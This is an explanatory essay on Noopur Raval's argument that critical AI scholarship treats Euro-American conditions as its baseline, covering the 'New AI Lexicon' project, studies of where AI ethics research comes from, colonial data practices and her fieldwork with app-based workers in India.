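# Noopur Raval's critique of Western assumptions in AI ethics and critical AI scholarship

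## Noopur Raval and the "New AI Lexicon" project

Noopur Raval, a scholar of information studies at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), argues that most writing on the ethics and politics of artificial intelligence treats conditions in Europe and North America as the norm. Researchers assume the laws, infrastructure and worries of those places, then apply the resulting ideas in countries where the assumptions may not hold. Raval directs this criticism largely at people who already criticise the AI industry.

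The best-known statement of the argument is "A New AI Lexicon", a call for essays. Raval wrote it in January 2021 with Amba Kak, a colleague at the AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI. The call grew into a series of about forty short essays by many writers, each on one keyword. Raval had worked out parts of the argument earlier, in essays on informal work and on colonial record-keeping.

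### Raval's career

Raval studied the humanities before turning to computing. She earned her first degree, in media studies, English literature and psychology, from Christ University in Bangalore, and two more from Jawaharlal Nehru University in New Delhi, the second in cinema studies. According to a CV she wrote shortly before joining UCLA, in 2011 and 2012 she managed a programme for the Wikimedia Foundation and the Centre for Internet & Society in Bangalore, training and supporting volunteers who edited Wikipedia in ten Indian languages. She published an essay on "queering Wikipedia" in 2014.

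Raval's research that bears most directly on AI began in 2016, when she studied ride-hailing in Bangalore, both with and without apps, as an intern at Microsoft Research India. She returned in 2019 to work with Joyojeet Pal on a study of women and men who sell beauty and wellness services through apps, and of how caste, class and gender shape that trade. A grant of 21,000 dollars from Azim Premji University then paid for a comparative ethnography, a study based on close first-hand observation, of app-based taxi driving and food delivery in Mumbai and New Delhi. Raval recruited and mentored four graduate researchers for it. In 2020 she completed her doctorate at the University of California, Irvine, under Paul Dourish. New Books Network's *About Noopur Raval* describes its subject as the effects of the platform economy on life and labour in India.

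In 2017 Raval led user research on Microsoft's Project Sangam, a platform for training blue-collar workers in "emerging markets" and helping them find jobs, and gave the company design recommendations. The critique therefore comes from someone who has helped build and study such systems, and who spent years among workers without the settled employment that much Western writing on automation assumes.

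From 2020 to 2022 Raval was a postdoctoral researcher at AI Now, which was then part of New York University. She studied the global economy of "data work", the manual labour of preparing the material AI systems learn from. After a year at the University of California, Santa Cruz, she joined UCLA in the autumn of 2023. Her UCLA staff profile, *Noopur Raval*, lists a Hellman Fellows Award for 2025–26 and describes her main interest as the history behind present technologies, above all the legacies of colonialism in information and communication systems.

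### AI ethics and critical AI scholarship

AI ethics is work that states principles for AI, such as fairness, transparency and accountability, and tries to put them into practice. Auditing is a typical example. *Open Veins of Algorithmic Auditing* (2026), a paper on why the assessment of AI lags behind its use in poorer countries, defines an audit as a structured, independent evaluation that examines the training data, behaviour or effects of a particular system in use or close to it, and documents the findings. An auditor of a hiring program might check whether it rejects women more often than equally qualified men.

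Critical AI scholarship studies AI as a product of power, labour, institutions and history, and not only as a technical system with faults to fix. The introduction to GISWatch (2019), an edited volume on AI and human rights to which Raval contributed, is a short example. It lists familiar explanations for why AI systems go wrong: their builders are biased, the systems are opaque, or they rely on spurious correlations. It then adds an explanation that can apply alongside any of them, which is that a few people build these systems and impose them on everyone else. Better training data may fix a spurious correlation, but it doesn't change who makes the decisions.

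By 2021 many researchers thought this way, as Raval and Kak acknowledge. In the AI Now Institute's call, they credit critical thinking about AI with moving past the features and biases of single models, towards the racial, political, gendered and institutional legacies that shape real systems and the communities most exposed to their failures. Suppose a police force's face recognition software misidentifies dark-skinned people more often than light-skinned people. A researcher concerned with bias in the model measures the gap and asks for better training images. A critical researcher also asks why the police hold the photographs, where the cameras stand and whether anyone can contest a match, questions that would still matter if the software never made a mistake. In *An Agenda for Decolonizing Data Science*, Raval (2019) had gone further, calling it "somewhat futile" to demand accuracy, or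 accountability after the fact, from decisions that databases generate.

In the call, Raval and Kak accept the shift toward studying power and institutions, where much criticism of AI stops. They object that most of this thinking comes from the richer countries of the global North and "inadvertently" treats the infrastructure, regulation and history of Europe and America as the norm. Studying race and institutions doesn't by itself answer this objection, which concerns whose race relations and which institutions scholars study. The objection presumably applies to AI Now too, since it has published some of this work.

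"Global South" is a loose name for formerly colonised or poorer countries, and writers define it differently. *Open Veins of Algorithmic Auditing* uses it for Africa, Latin America and the Caribbean, South Asia and Southeast Asia, but notes the term's limitations. *Why Do We Need to Learn about Citational Practices?* (Citational Justice Collective, Ogan and colleagues, 2023) applies it to peoples who have suffered colonisation or other oppression, and uses the plural "Souths" to reflect their variety. India fits both definitions, but an Indigenous community in Canada fits only the second. Raval and Kak mostly use the name geographically, though they also promised to give preference to essays on marginalised communities in the North.

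Some writers prefer "majority world" to "Global South" because most people live there. Payal Arora, a professor at Utrecht University who works on inclusive AI, uses it in an interview with the development magazine D+C, although the magazine's introduction of her uses "Global South". Raval's usage has moved the same way, from "global South" in the 2019–2021 texts to "majority world" in the UCLA profile.

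### The call and its models

The project's full title was "A New AI Lexicon: Responses and Challenges to the Critical AI Discourse". It was public by 14 January 2021, when Joy Lisi Rankin, another colleague at AI Now, announced it on a mailing list for historians of computing in a notice headed *Call for proposals*.

Raval and Kak wanted essays of 1,000 to 1,500 words. Contributors could respond to, challenge or reframe a word that critical AI research already relied on, or propose one that it lacked. In its call for essays, the AI Now Institute suggested words including fairness, transparency, accountability, bias, auditing, explainability, "social good", and "ghost labor", the hidden human work behind AI, such as labelling images. The institute also asked whether these words should mean something else, or require something more, when a writer applies them to a particular community outside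 the West. For example, it asked what exactly should be fair there and what people need transparency about.

The project asked contributors to draw on evidence from archives, fieldwork, journalism or critical quantitative research concerning the global South or links between countries. The essays were short, with room for perhaps one worked case each. The Lexicon can therefore show that a term fits badly somewhere, but it is less suited to showing how often or how widely this happens.

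The call invited academics, activists and journalists, especially people early in their careers, to send at least two pitches of 300 words each. Every contributor would receive editorial help, but AI Now could pay only some of them and gave preference to junior scholars and people from minoritised communities. Raval and Kak also welcomed interviews with overlooked participants in the AI economy, essays in several voices and experimental formats.

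They named two models. The older is *Keywords* (1976) by Raymond Williams, a Welsh critic and socialist who helped to found cultural studies. Stephen Heath recounts in *Raymond Williams and Keywords* that the book began as an appendix to Williams's *Culture and Society* (1958), but the publisher cut the appendix for length. Williams had found that he could not understand even the word "culture" without tracing how its meaning had changed through history, and *Keywords* traces such changes for 109 words. He insisted that it was "not a neutral review of meanings". In his view, people inherit such a vocabulary from particular historical and social conditions, and he wanted them to use it consciously and critically and be able to change it.

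The second model is *A is for Another: A Dictionary of AI*, an online work by Maya Indira Ganesh. The University of Cambridge's *Maya Indira Ganesh* describes her as a technology researcher who spent fifteen years working on gender justice, technology and human rights with Indian and international organisations. According to the description reproduced in Donestech's *A Is For Another*, her dictionary presents how intelligence, humans, machines, data and mind appear across different cosmologies, sciences and artistic practices. Unlike a technical glossary, it gives several meanings of "intelligence".

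The Lexicon borrows from both Williams and Ganesh. Williams supplied the idea that a familiar word carries a history its users may not notice, and Ganesh set a precedent for treating the vocabulary of AI as plural. Raval and Kak's main change was to ask contributors to take words from one place to another and report what happened to them, whereas Williams had followed words through time. Williams also wrote his entries himself and could hold them to one view, which the Lexicon, as an edited series, could not do and did not attempt.

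### The essays

In *Launching 'A New AI Lexicon'*, Raval and Kak (2021) reported on 22 June that the editors had received more than 130 pitches and selected over 40 essays. The call required at least two pitches from each applicant, so the number of applicants may have been lower. The editors gave no breakdown by country, so the totals show interest in the question but not where it came from.

The first two essays were "Care" by Hannah Zeavin, a historian of teletherapy, on platforms that turn care into a source of data, and "Maintenance" by Anna and Kelly Pendergrast, on the duty to look after an AI system once it exists. As Raval and Kak summarise them, neither depends on a setting outside the West, and the call did not restrict contributors to the global South. The Lexicon is therefore broader than the geographical argument, and not all its essays are evidence for that argument.

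Other entries are closer to Raval's critique. The AI Now Institute published essays on modernity and coloniality in July 2021, caste in November, and gender in December. Some titles are common terms in the field, such as "Surveillance" and "Human Rights". Others come from languages other than English. The AI Now Institute's list for September includes "Muga adaiyaalam thozhilnutpam", a Tamil phrase that the essay's title translates as "face identity technology".

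Sources differ slightly on the size of the finished series. The launch announcement gives "over 40" essays and Raval's CV gives 45, while *Glossary of AI Glossaries*, a directory last updated in March 2026, records 42 terms. The last two figures may both be right, because the editors expected several essays to share a keyword.

### Who wrote what

Raval and Kak co-wrote both the call, with assistance from Alejandro Calcaño, and the launch announcement. The claim about a Euro-American baseline, in the form most readers encounter, is therefore theirs jointly. The keyword essays are by individual contributors, and AI Now files them as guest posts. An essay's inclusion in the series is evidence that the editors thought it worth publishing, but not that Raval agrees with it.

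Raval is the sole author of three shorter works. *Automating informality* (2019), written for GISWatch while Raval was a doctoral student, examines app-based work in India and warns against "a wholesale embrace of universal (or Western) AI futures". *An Agenda for Decolonizing Data Science*, a reply to an essay by the historian Manan Asif, connects present-day databases with how colonial governments classified their subjects. Raval asks that historians of colonialism be included in discussions of data science, so that something "more meaningful and deliberate" can replace general ethical formulas that arrive after the fact. Raval's reply is dated 2019, but the CV lists it under 2020. *Interrupting Invisibility in a Global World* (2021) discusses the term "invisible labor", which several disciplines had adopted for gig work and small paid tasks done online.

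Both 2019 essays appeared before Raval joined AI Now. They show that Raval already distrusted universal accounts of AI before the joint project began, for reasons drawn from Indian labour markets and colonial history. Neither essay sets out to criticise critical AI scholarship as a field, so they contain only part of the Lexicon's claim. The first essay's passages on beauty workers rest on fieldwork Raval did with Pal. Raval also wrote with Simiran Lalvani on the moral economy of platform work (2022) and with Rida Qadri on mutual aid (2021).

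Since the Lexicon, Raval's published research has focused more on labour than on the vocabulary of AI ethics. The CSAuthors database entry *Noopur Raval* lists a single computing paper after 2022, a 2025 conference paper on unions and collective life in "a city in crisis". The database would miss essays and book chapters, and Raval's CV from just before the move to UCLA listed one forthcoming chapter, on labour and values in the production of AI, for a volume from Stanford's Digital Civil Society Lab. UCLA's *Dr. Noopur Raval* (2025), a speaker's biography for a campus event, mentions research on high-tech and low-tech labour and on AI politics in the majority world, and highlights technology's role in "projects of the good life". These interests continue those of 2021, but none of these later items restates or revises the argument about the baseline, and the joint call remains its fullest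 statement.

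## The argument that critical AI scholarship takes Europe and America as its baseline

Raval and Kak wrote the call to attract essays, but it also contains an argument, with three premises and a conclusion:

1. Most critical thinking about AI comes from the global North and inadvertently takes Euro-American conditions as its baseline, meaning what a theory silently treats as normal.
2. Scholars use "AI" for a narrow set of predictive systems, and so overlook the older classifications, on paper and in databases, that those systems rest on.
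3. In the global South, governments and companies constantly make and unmake infrastructure and data schemes, and colonial legacies shape law and record-keeping.
4. Scholars therefore cannot assume that fairness, transparency and accountability mean the same there, or matter in the same way.

Raval and Kak claim only that a scholar needs evidence before assuming that fairness means the same thing in Lagos or Lucknow as in Europe or America. They don't claim that its meaning differs. They also separate a word's meaning from what they call its "meaningful import". People may fully understand a right to an explanation and still get little from it if no office handles complaints.

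### Where the scholarship comes from

Several groups have counted where scholars of AI ethics work. Abdullah Hasan Safir, a doctoral student at Cambridge, and colleagues analysed nearly 6,000 publications from 1960 to 2024, along with their patterns of citation and collaboration. Gates Cambridge's *Global South voices 'marginalised in AI Ethics'* (2025) reports that 44 of the top 50 institutions were in Europe or North America, four in Australia and two in Asia. None were in Latin America, sub-Saharan Africa, or the Middle East and North Africa.

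Shrestha, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *Whose fairness?*, found a similar pattern in 692 papers on AI bias. First authors in the United States wrote 48.7% of them. The American share was higher, at 58.3%, among papers on general fairness methods, which supply definitions and tests to researchers in fields such as medicine. First authors in India wrote 20 papers, about 3% of the total. Shrestha and colleagues searched mainly English-language databases, so the true imbalance may be smaller, though they doubt that wider coverage would reverse it.

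Where authors work doesn't determine what they write about. Raval and Kak, for example, wrote the call at an institute in New York. Safir and colleagues therefore also considered subject matter, and concluded that only a small percentage of papers in prestigious venues discuss the ethical problems AI raises in non-Western countries. They add that even fewer do so appropriately, a judgement that depends on their standard.

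In the call, Raval and Kak name FAccT, the leading conference on fairness, accountability and transparency, as a place where critical AI research appears. In *WEIRD FAccTs*, Septiandri, Constantinides and colleagues (2023) reviewed 416 FAccT papers from 2018 to 2022 and analysed the 128 that used data about people whose country could be identified. In 84% of these, all the people were from Western countries, and in 63% they were all from the United States. Many papers reused a few existing datasets, such as American census surveys and records of criminal defendants. The limited variety in countries came from researchers who interviewed or surveyed people themselves.

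Stephen Downes, a Canadian writer on education and technology, accepted the "small percentage" in Safir and colleagues' paper and asked in what field it had ever been otherwise. He was more doubtful that AI ethics is helping to create "a new techno-political order". He replied that people who publish in prestigious venues believe they are defining that order, but nobody asked them to or put them in charge.

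The available figures partly answer his question about other fields. They suggest that AI ethics, which criticises the AI industry for its narrow outlook, is itself more concentrated in the West than some neighbouring fields. *WEIRD ICWSM* (2024) reports that 37% of papers at a conference on social media research used only Western data, compared with 76% at CHI, the main conference on how people use computers, and 84% at FAccT. Tint (2026), in *NLP needs Diversity outside of 'Diversity'*, compared 150 prominent researchers on fairness, bias and ethics in language technology with 600 who work on its other topics. In this sample, 48% of the fairness group were at North American institutions and 10% at Asian ones, compared with 40% and 27% of the other group. Only two of the researchers were based in Africa, one of them in the fairness group.

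Downes's other point is harder to answer, because a count of papers can't show that ministers or companies act on them. But Raval and Kak's premise is about scholarship, so it could be true even if nobody outside universities read any of it. If Downes is right, the premise is only somewhat less urgent.

These counts don't directly measure a baseline, since an author can use American data and say clearly that the results may hold only in America. Some direct evidence comes from *Same Stereotypes, Different Term?*, for which Radiya-Dixit and Christin (2025) interviewed 20 people who work on AI ethics and global politics. A Latin American researcher, whom they call Gabriela, said that reviewers expect her to justify studying her own country, while American researchers never mention that their work is about the United States. She compared this to web addresses, saying, "They just say .com and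 that's the U.S." A South Asian professor in North America, called Sid, said the habit was fading. Reviewers used to ask him to add "in South Africa" to a title, though they never asked for the equivalent when a study was American or European, and they have now stopped. Both accounts match the practice that Raval and Kak describe, but two people's experience can't show how common it is.

### AI in the news

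In *The Many Morals of AI*, Piper and Pearman (2026) compared 8,924 news articles about AI from twelve English-language news organisations in North America, China, India and the Middle East, published between January 2022 and September 2024. They had two language models state the moral of each story and reduce it to a few keywords. "Risk", "exploitation", "greed" and "bias" were more typical of North American stories, while words such as "development", "prosperity" and "cooperation" were more typical of the other regions.

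This may give Raval and Kak some support, since it suggests that worries about bias are partly regional. But most of the difference between North American coverage and coverage elsewhere seems to come from how North American journalists write about everything. Piper and Pearman also looked at 4,000 articles that weren't mainly about AI and found that North American news was more negative in general. They estimated that 33% of its AI stories were negative, compared with 41% of its other stories. North American coverage was 15.1 percentage points more likely to carry a cautionary moral than coverage elsewhere, but only 5.0 points more likely once they allowed for the negative tone.

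The study shows that news readers in Toronto and Delhi see different concerns about AI, so a research agenda that seems obvious in one city may not seem so in the other. It covers journalists, so it can't show what scholars assume. Its sample also leaves out Africa and Latin America, and everything published in Hindi, Arabic or Chinese. It includes *China Daily*, which the Chinese state owns, and a shortage of warnings there may reflect limits on the press more than a lack of worry.

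### Colonial records and the meaning of "AI"

In the AI Now Institute's call, Raval and Kak object that scholars use "AI" as a catch-all for machine learning and other algorithms that produce predictions or decisions. This directs attention away from "analog and digital forms of social and political classifications" that came first. The call gives no historical example, but Raval's 2019 essay on data science has several, mostly from British India.

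One example is fingerprinting. Raval relies on the historian Chandak Sengoopta, who argues in *Imprint of the Raj* that routinely identifying civilians would have been unthinkable within Britain at the time. In India, colonial officials wanted to identify and track potential criminals, especially after the 1857 uprising against British rule, and fingerprinting developed there to meet that demand. On this account, a standard tool of modern identification began as a way to control colonial subjects.

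Raval's other main example is Herbert Hope Risley, a colonial administrator and anthropologist. Officials like Risley produced regular census surveys and detailed handbooks that sorted Indians by caste, tribe, occupation and supposed race, with sample photographs. Raval calls these "early databases", because an administrator could look up a group and learn what to expect of its members.

Colonial officials picked out only what seemed to bear on danger, such as a person's or their community's history of poverty, disease or violence. They used this information to judge how much of a threat the person might pose to the colonial state. In Raval's phrase, this turned the native into "a risky subject". Raval compares the method with present-day risk assessment, in which a program might use the records of similar people to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. In both cases, officials treat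 an individual according to what they believe about a group.

The two examples support the premise to different degrees. Fingerprinting has a continuous history, and police forces and India's national identity system, Aadhaar, still use it. With Risley, Raval shows only a resemblance. In their call, Raval and Kak make a stronger claim, that older classifications "constitute the foundations" of many AI systems. To show this for a particular system, a historian would have to trace a category, such as the name of a caste, from the colonial census into a modern register and then into the data that a model learns from. Such a link is plausible wherever a model learns from government records, because some official once had to choose the categories, but it has to be shown case by case.

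Raval also concludes more broadly that exploitative or violent use "is not incidental" to technology. The essay's other examples include photographic technology that could represent only light skin, and China's refinement of facial recognition to pick out Uighur Muslims. Raval extends the criticism to development agencies that collect large amounts of data on poor people to help them, on the assumption that people must be made completely knowable before anyone can "empower" them. These cases fit the conclusion, but others fit less easily. Independent India, for example, has used official lists of castes to reserve university places and government jobs for groups that suffered discrimination. Such records can therefore support redress as well as control, depending on who uses them and for what.

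The narrower point about attention is convincing even without the broader one. If a register puts people in the wrong category, an auditor who examines only the model that uses the register will miss the cause of the resulting errors. Researchers have paid much more attention to chatbots since 2021, so the everyday meaning of "AI" has widened to include newer software, but not paper records.

### Unstable data schemes

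Raval and Kak write that AI in the global South is "far less uniform and totalizing" than in the North. Without naming a specific scheme, they attribute this to struggles over legislation and record-keeping, badly handled digitisation and dependence on foreign companies, which they say have made data handling unreliable and contested.

Kenya's identity register is a clear case. In 2019 the government began enrolling residents in Huduma Namba, a biometric database meant to combine scattered official records, and tens of millions of people registered. In October 2021 Kenya's High Court quashed the rollout of its identity cards because the government had not first assessed the risks to people's data. The next government replaced Huduma Namba with another scheme, Maisha Namba. A scholar who had studied Huduma Namba in 2020 as the settled basis of a surveillance state would have treated a short-lived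 scheme as permanent.

The Kenyan case also somewhat weakens the conclusion Raval and Kak want to reach. Those who challenged the cards won by invoking the requirement for a data protection impact assessment, which Kenya had adopted in 2019 and which closely resembles one in European law. Accountability in a fairly European sense therefore had considerable "import" there. Abandoned schemes aren't unique to the South either. Britain abolished its identity cards in 2010 and destroyed the register. A few cases can't establish the comparison the call makes between regions.

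Unreliable data can do harm even when a scheme continues. Aditi, a researcher in India whom Radiya-Dixit and Christin interviewed, described companies selling tools that predict where crime will occur. GPS doesn't reach many areas, so the tools rely on flawed maps, and their predictions often implicate marginalised communities who live in those areas. Publishing the tools' code would make them more transparent in the usual sense but wouldn't show which streets are missing from the maps.

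Another interviewee, Kwali, a Nigerian based in Namibia, gave an example of foreign dependence. Kwali said that American agencies pay for much of Namibia's public health data and know more than any other organisation in the country. A decision in Washington could end such an arrangement even after it has worked well for years. Radiya-Dixit and Christin cite the shutdown of the US Agency for International Development as a reason for researchers to seek other funding.

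### Whether fairness means the same everywhere

A universalist can accept all three premises but not the conclusion. On this view, fairness is the same idea everywhere, roughly that people in relevantly similar positions should be treated similarly, and only its application varies. An American may worry about race where an Indian worries about caste, but both are asking whether someone lost out on a job because of an irrelevant difference. *A Systematic Mapping on Software Fairness* (2025), a literature review, takes this position in one sentence, describing fairness as a universal concept whose interpretation "can vary significantly across different societies".

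The universalist can also point to agreement among AI ethics documents. ORF America's *Reframing AI Governance with LMIC-Led Leadership* cites a 2019 review by Jobin and colleagues of 84 such documents, of which 86% included transparency and 81% justice. But this is weak evidence of agreement across the world, because most such documents come from the North. A later review of more than 200, which ORF America also cites, traced 66% to Western Europe and North America and less than 5% to regions such as Africa, South Asia and Latin America.

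The better universalist argument is that the critique's own examples rely on shared ideas. Kwali called data protection "a Global North agenda pushed on the South", but added that Nigerians still value privacy, though they may worry more about their family's and neighbours' privacy than their own. A European reader can easily recognise this as privacy. Likewise, at a 2023 panel summarised in CITAP's *AI governance for the majority world*, the legal scholar Chinmayi Arun observed that the prevailing legal approach to technology prioritises free speech and innovation, whereas a majority-world view might prioritise preventing violence and protecting minorities. She was describing people who have different priorities but understand one another's values.

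The universalist is probably right, at least in these cases, that the meaning is shared and only the application varies, but the application matters a great deal. If privacy belongs to a household, a consent form signed by one member doesn't protect it. If preventing violence comes before free expression, a platform should remove different posts than if the order were reversed. Making a system fair consists mostly of deciding whom to compare, whose permission to seek and which value gives way, so a universal definition that settles none of these questions may be of little help.

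The argument supports a narrower claim, that scholars who apply one country's standard in another should check that the groups, records and institutions it depends on exist there too. Shrestha and colleagues, who are sympathetic to the critique, admit that their data "do not directly establish" that methods from a few countries work less well elsewhere. The stronger claim, that accountability might hardly matter in parts of the South, has less support, because the unreliable records and weak regulators that can make accountability difficult to obtain are also a reason to want it.

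### "Global South" and "majority world"

One could also object to the call's language, because Raval and Kak accuse scholars of generalising from Europe and America but make general statements themselves about "the global South", a label that covers more than 70 countries.

Radiya-Dixit and Christin asked their 20 interviewees about the label. They had looked for people whose profiles or publications mentioned both AI ethics and global politics, approached 60, and interviewed only in English. The interviews therefore show what people who know the term well find wrong with it, but not how widely others share their complaints.

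Interviewees mainly objected that the term lumps very different places together. Layla, who works for a technology company in Europe, noted that China and India can bargain with powerful states as Ghana and Zimbabwe can't. Palesa, a South African government researcher, said that China supplies internet cables to Africa, sets the terms and then presents itself as a fellow member of the global South. Differences within countries can be just as large. Carmo, a Black Brazilian, thought that the lives of Black Brazilians often have more in common with those of lower castes in India than with those of white elites in São Paulo.

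They also found the term condescending. Hakim, an Ethiopian based in Europe, recalled a panel moderator who kept asking about AI regulation "in Africa", as if 54 countries shared one policy. Others said it suggests people who can't understand technology, or a market waiting for American products. Yet 18 of the 20 had used the term in their own online profiles or writing, only two of them in an openly critical way. Several said they had little choice, because Northern reviewers and funders recognise it. Hakim said Westerners pay more attention to work that uses it.

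Some scholars prefer "majority world" to "Global South". At the 2023 panel, Arun explained why she had stopped saying "Global South", and the anthropologist Sareeta Amrute praised the newer term for drawing attention to the large number of people whom powerful institutions affect but don't listen to. Palesa was unconvinced. In her experience, the people who speak of a "global majority" are mostly scholars from the South who have moved to Northern institutions, and the phrase hasn't caught on among researchers where she works. Radiya-Dixit and Christin expect any replacement to eventually pick up the same stereotypes, as "Global South" did after it began to replace "Third World". They recommend naming the country or community instead, and using a specific framework, such as anti-caste theory, to connect different places.

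Raval and Kak partly anticipated this. In the call they warn that it isn't enough to say that caste "takes on a racial function" in a database, because caste practices also vary greatly between regions of South Asia. It would be a mistake to treat caste as India's version of race, or to assume that it works the same way in Tamil Nadu and Punjab. But they don't apply this caution to their own statement about unstable infrastructure, which treats the whole global South alike. That statement would be easier to defend if it were about Kenya or a particular Indian state.

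The objection weakens the conclusion less, because if countries in the South differ greatly from one another, scholars have more reason to check what fairness requires in each. They would also have to check when applying a standard from Delhi in Chennai or Nairobi, not only when applying one from California.

The term "Euro-America" also obscures differences between Europe and the United States. When Raval and Kak wrote the call, the European Union had a general data protection law and the United States had no federal equivalent, so there was no single Euro-American set of rules for scholars to treat as normal. Paper counts suggest that the baseline is more American than European. In Shrestha and colleagues' sample, 337 papers had first authors in the United States, compared with 47 in Britain and 39 in Germany.

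## Informal and invisible work as a test of Western accounts of AI and labour

Raval has gathered more evidence about work than about any other part of the argument over the Euro-American baseline. By the time she completed her dissertation, *Platform-Living* (Raval, 2020), she had interviewed more than 100 platform workers in at least five cities. "Automating Informality", her 2019 essay for GISWatch, draws on some of this fieldwork to argue that the usual accounts of AI and jobs fit India badly.

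### Informality and secure jobs

Raval defines informal work as work that is unregistered or too small in scale to register, and that the state doesn't adequately regulate or tax. It often has no clear employer. A woman who threads eyebrows in her neighbours' homes for cash, for example, works informally. More than 60% of the world's employment is informal, according to a 2018 report by the International Labour Organization, a United Nations agency, which Raval cites. She gives a figure of over 80% for employment outside agriculture in India.

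The level of informal work varies between countries. Grohmann (2025), in *Labor-atories of Digital Economies*, puts it at about 40% of workers in Brazil. App-based work is much less common. NITI Aayog, the Indian government's policy institute, estimated that India had 7.7 million gig workers in 2020–21 and projected 23.5 million by 2029–30, according to Business Standard's *Gig workers' social security* (2026). Raval's fieldwork is mostly about such workers, so it covers only a small and fairly new part of the informal economy that her statistics describe.

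Western researchers often tell one of two stories about AI and work. In the first, machines take people's jobs. The best-known source for this story is a 2013 paper by Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne, who estimated that about 47% of US jobs were susceptible to automation. In the second, apps such as Uber turn secure employment into precarious work. Raval finds this story in writers such as Nick Srnicek and Trebor Scholz, who describe platforms as helping to erode a class of permanent salaried employees.

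The story that work has become precarious applies only to people who once had secure jobs. Narasimha, a driver whom Raval interviewed in Bangalore, had no such job to lose when he joined Ola, an Indian ride-hailing app. His family farmed in Tumkur until repeated droughts made farming too expensive, and he found work driving for a construction site. When the project ended, he had to wait or look for another. Driving for Ola paid less, but it got him away from the dust and the long nights on duty, and he hoped to earn enough to restore the farm.

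The story about machines depends less on secure jobs. Software can take customers from a self-employed translator as easily as it takes a job from a salaried one, and the self-employed translator gets no redundancy pay. The Western baseline is a bigger problem in the forecasts. At a panel in New Delhi in January 2026, Helani Galpaya, who runs the Asian policy research group LIRNEasia, questioned the assumption, made in estimates of a country's exposure to AI, that a job in Asia involves the same tasks as the same job in America or another rich country (LIRNEasia, 2026). A clerk in a small Indian shop may also serve customers and make deliveries, for example, and a forecast based on American clerks would then overstate how much of the job software could do.

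Such forecasts also give little information about people who have yet to find a job. Raval points out that many rich countries have ageing workforces, whereas the median age in Africa was 19.4 in 2019. For a government with millions of young people looking for work, the number of new jobs may matter more than the number of existing jobs at risk.

Grohmann, a Brazilian scholar of digital labour, reached a similar conclusion from Latin American evidence. He at first thought Brazil was a special case, because short-term work had long been normal there, so the idea of a new "gig economy" didn't fit. But researchers from China, India and South Africa told him much the same about their own countries. He decided that the concept came from a few countries that had once had a welfare state, and that those countries were the exception.

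### Heteromation and new gatekeepers

Raval expected "heteromation" more than outright replacement in the near future. Hamid Ekbia and Bonnie Nardi coined the term for a new division of labour between people and machines. In ride-hailing, software takes over the dispatcher's work of matching drivers with passengers and setting fares. A person still drives, but must now also maintain a rating and perhaps take selfies to prove attendance.

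Raval uses "heteromation" more neutrally than Ekbia and Nardi do. *What is digital labor and how does it change us?* (2021), a review of their 2017 book, describes heteromation as a way for industries to "harvest financial value from life" while giving little back. Raval leaves open whether workers gain or lose from the new arrangement. She also limited her claim to the near term, which may be ending for some work. Galpaya said automation was already making many low-paid data-labelling gigs in South Asia obsolete.

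In her GISWatch essay, Raval describes how heteromation works in an informal labour market. Caste, gender, religion and language had long determined who did which work in India. A migrant who wanted a job in the city needed contacts, references and proof of residence. Apps let many newcomers get around these barriers and find at least temporary work. But the company that runs the app becomes a new gatekeeper, because it decides who may work and on what terms. Mark Graham and colleagues had seen the same thing in sub-Saharan Africa and called it "reintermediation", meaning that a new middleman replaces the old ones.

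In 2019, Raval and four research fellows found that ties of family, language and region still did a great deal to support app-based workers in Mumbai and Delhi. Fleet owners had also become important to the finances of ride-hailing, which put another middleman between some drivers and the app.

Platforms in India depend on middle-class customers, some of whom distrust people of certain castes, religions or tribes. Raval argues that companies reassure these customers by collecting workers' biometric data and tracking their location and activity minute by minute, which the companies regard as "brand management". Workers from groups that already faced suspicion are therefore monitored more closely.

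Ratings give customers another way to act on prejudice, and workers usually can't rate customers in return. A worker who had been thrown out of a customer's house asked why they can't, in an article published by TARSHI, an Indian organisation that works on sexuality and rights. The article says that such workers regularly face discrimination over caste and religion. Prejudice plausibly affects ratings, but the size of the effect is unknown because neither Raval's essay nor this testimony compares the ratings of workers from different castes.

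### Beauty workers in Bangalore

Much of the essay's argument about platform work comes from a study of an app that sends beauticians and massage therapists to customers' homes. For *Making a "Pro"*, Raval and Pal (2019) interviewed the app's workers, including about 25 women in Bangalore, as well as trainers, customers and company employees. Raval also watched the company recruit and train people.

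The women valued being able to choose their hours. One, who had closed her own parlour after her second child was born, explains in Raval's *Infusing Care in the Gig Economy* that she earns less than before but can take work whenever she wants. She switches the app off when her in-laws visit, and most of them don't know she works. At least four of the women had left without notice, stayed away for more than a month, then retrained and returned without any obvious penalty, which a salon might not have allowed so easily.

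They were comparing the app with salons, which could be harsh employers. One woman said she had brought in 100,000 to 150,000 rupees of business a month for a salon that paid her 25,000. Another said that work in a luxury hotel's salon sometimes went on until ten at night. These accounts don't show that app work is better than a job with fixed hours and paid leave, but few of these women could have expected one.

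Raval also found that the app brought some workers more respect. A masseuse said that security guards, rickshaw drivers and strangers used to make sexual remarks as she travelled to and from clients. Once she could mention the app's name, they treated her more like a company employee than a "beauty-parlour girl".

The findings come from one app in one city, and the interviews probably missed women who had tried it and given up. Flexibility also left family restrictions in place. The woman who hid her job from her in-laws had found a way to earn money, but she still had to meet their expectations. Raval and Pal recognised such tensions and concluded that the company's wish to turn workers into entrepreneurs clashed with the realities of gender, class and caste.

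Western scholars have long objected that "flexibility" hides the harms of app work. Raval's essay for GISWatch fairly presents their argument that low pay forces people to work long hours, and that the app's promise of service at any time requires a "reserve army" of workers who can never really log off. She accepts that the work does serious harm, but replies that many workers know this and have reasons to accept it for a while, such as paying off a loan or buying a vehicle. They told researchers that it was "not permanent work".

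The reply is a good answer to anyone who thinks the workers are deceived, but it doesn't depend on the workers being in the South. In 2018 Raval and Sian Lindley studied about 20 people in Cambridge and London, including plumbers, nannies and Deliveroo riders, and found that they too arranged irregular work around family and social obligations. Raval notes that permanent jobs have often been a poor fit for single parents, migrants and disabled people. Measuring all work against a permanent job is therefore a mistake in research on Britain as well.

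### Later evidence on flexibility and dignity

In January 2024 hundreds of women, many of them beauticians, gathered outside the Hyderabad office of Urban Company, an app for home services. CASTAC's *India's Gig-Work Economy*, a blog series on platform work, reports that they were protesting mainly against "auto-assign". Workers had previously chosen their own jobs and hours, but under auto-assign they marked when they were free and the app assigned them jobs. Flexibility was a main reason the women had joined, so the protest supports what Raval and Pal found about their motives, and it also shows how easily a company can take that flexibility away.

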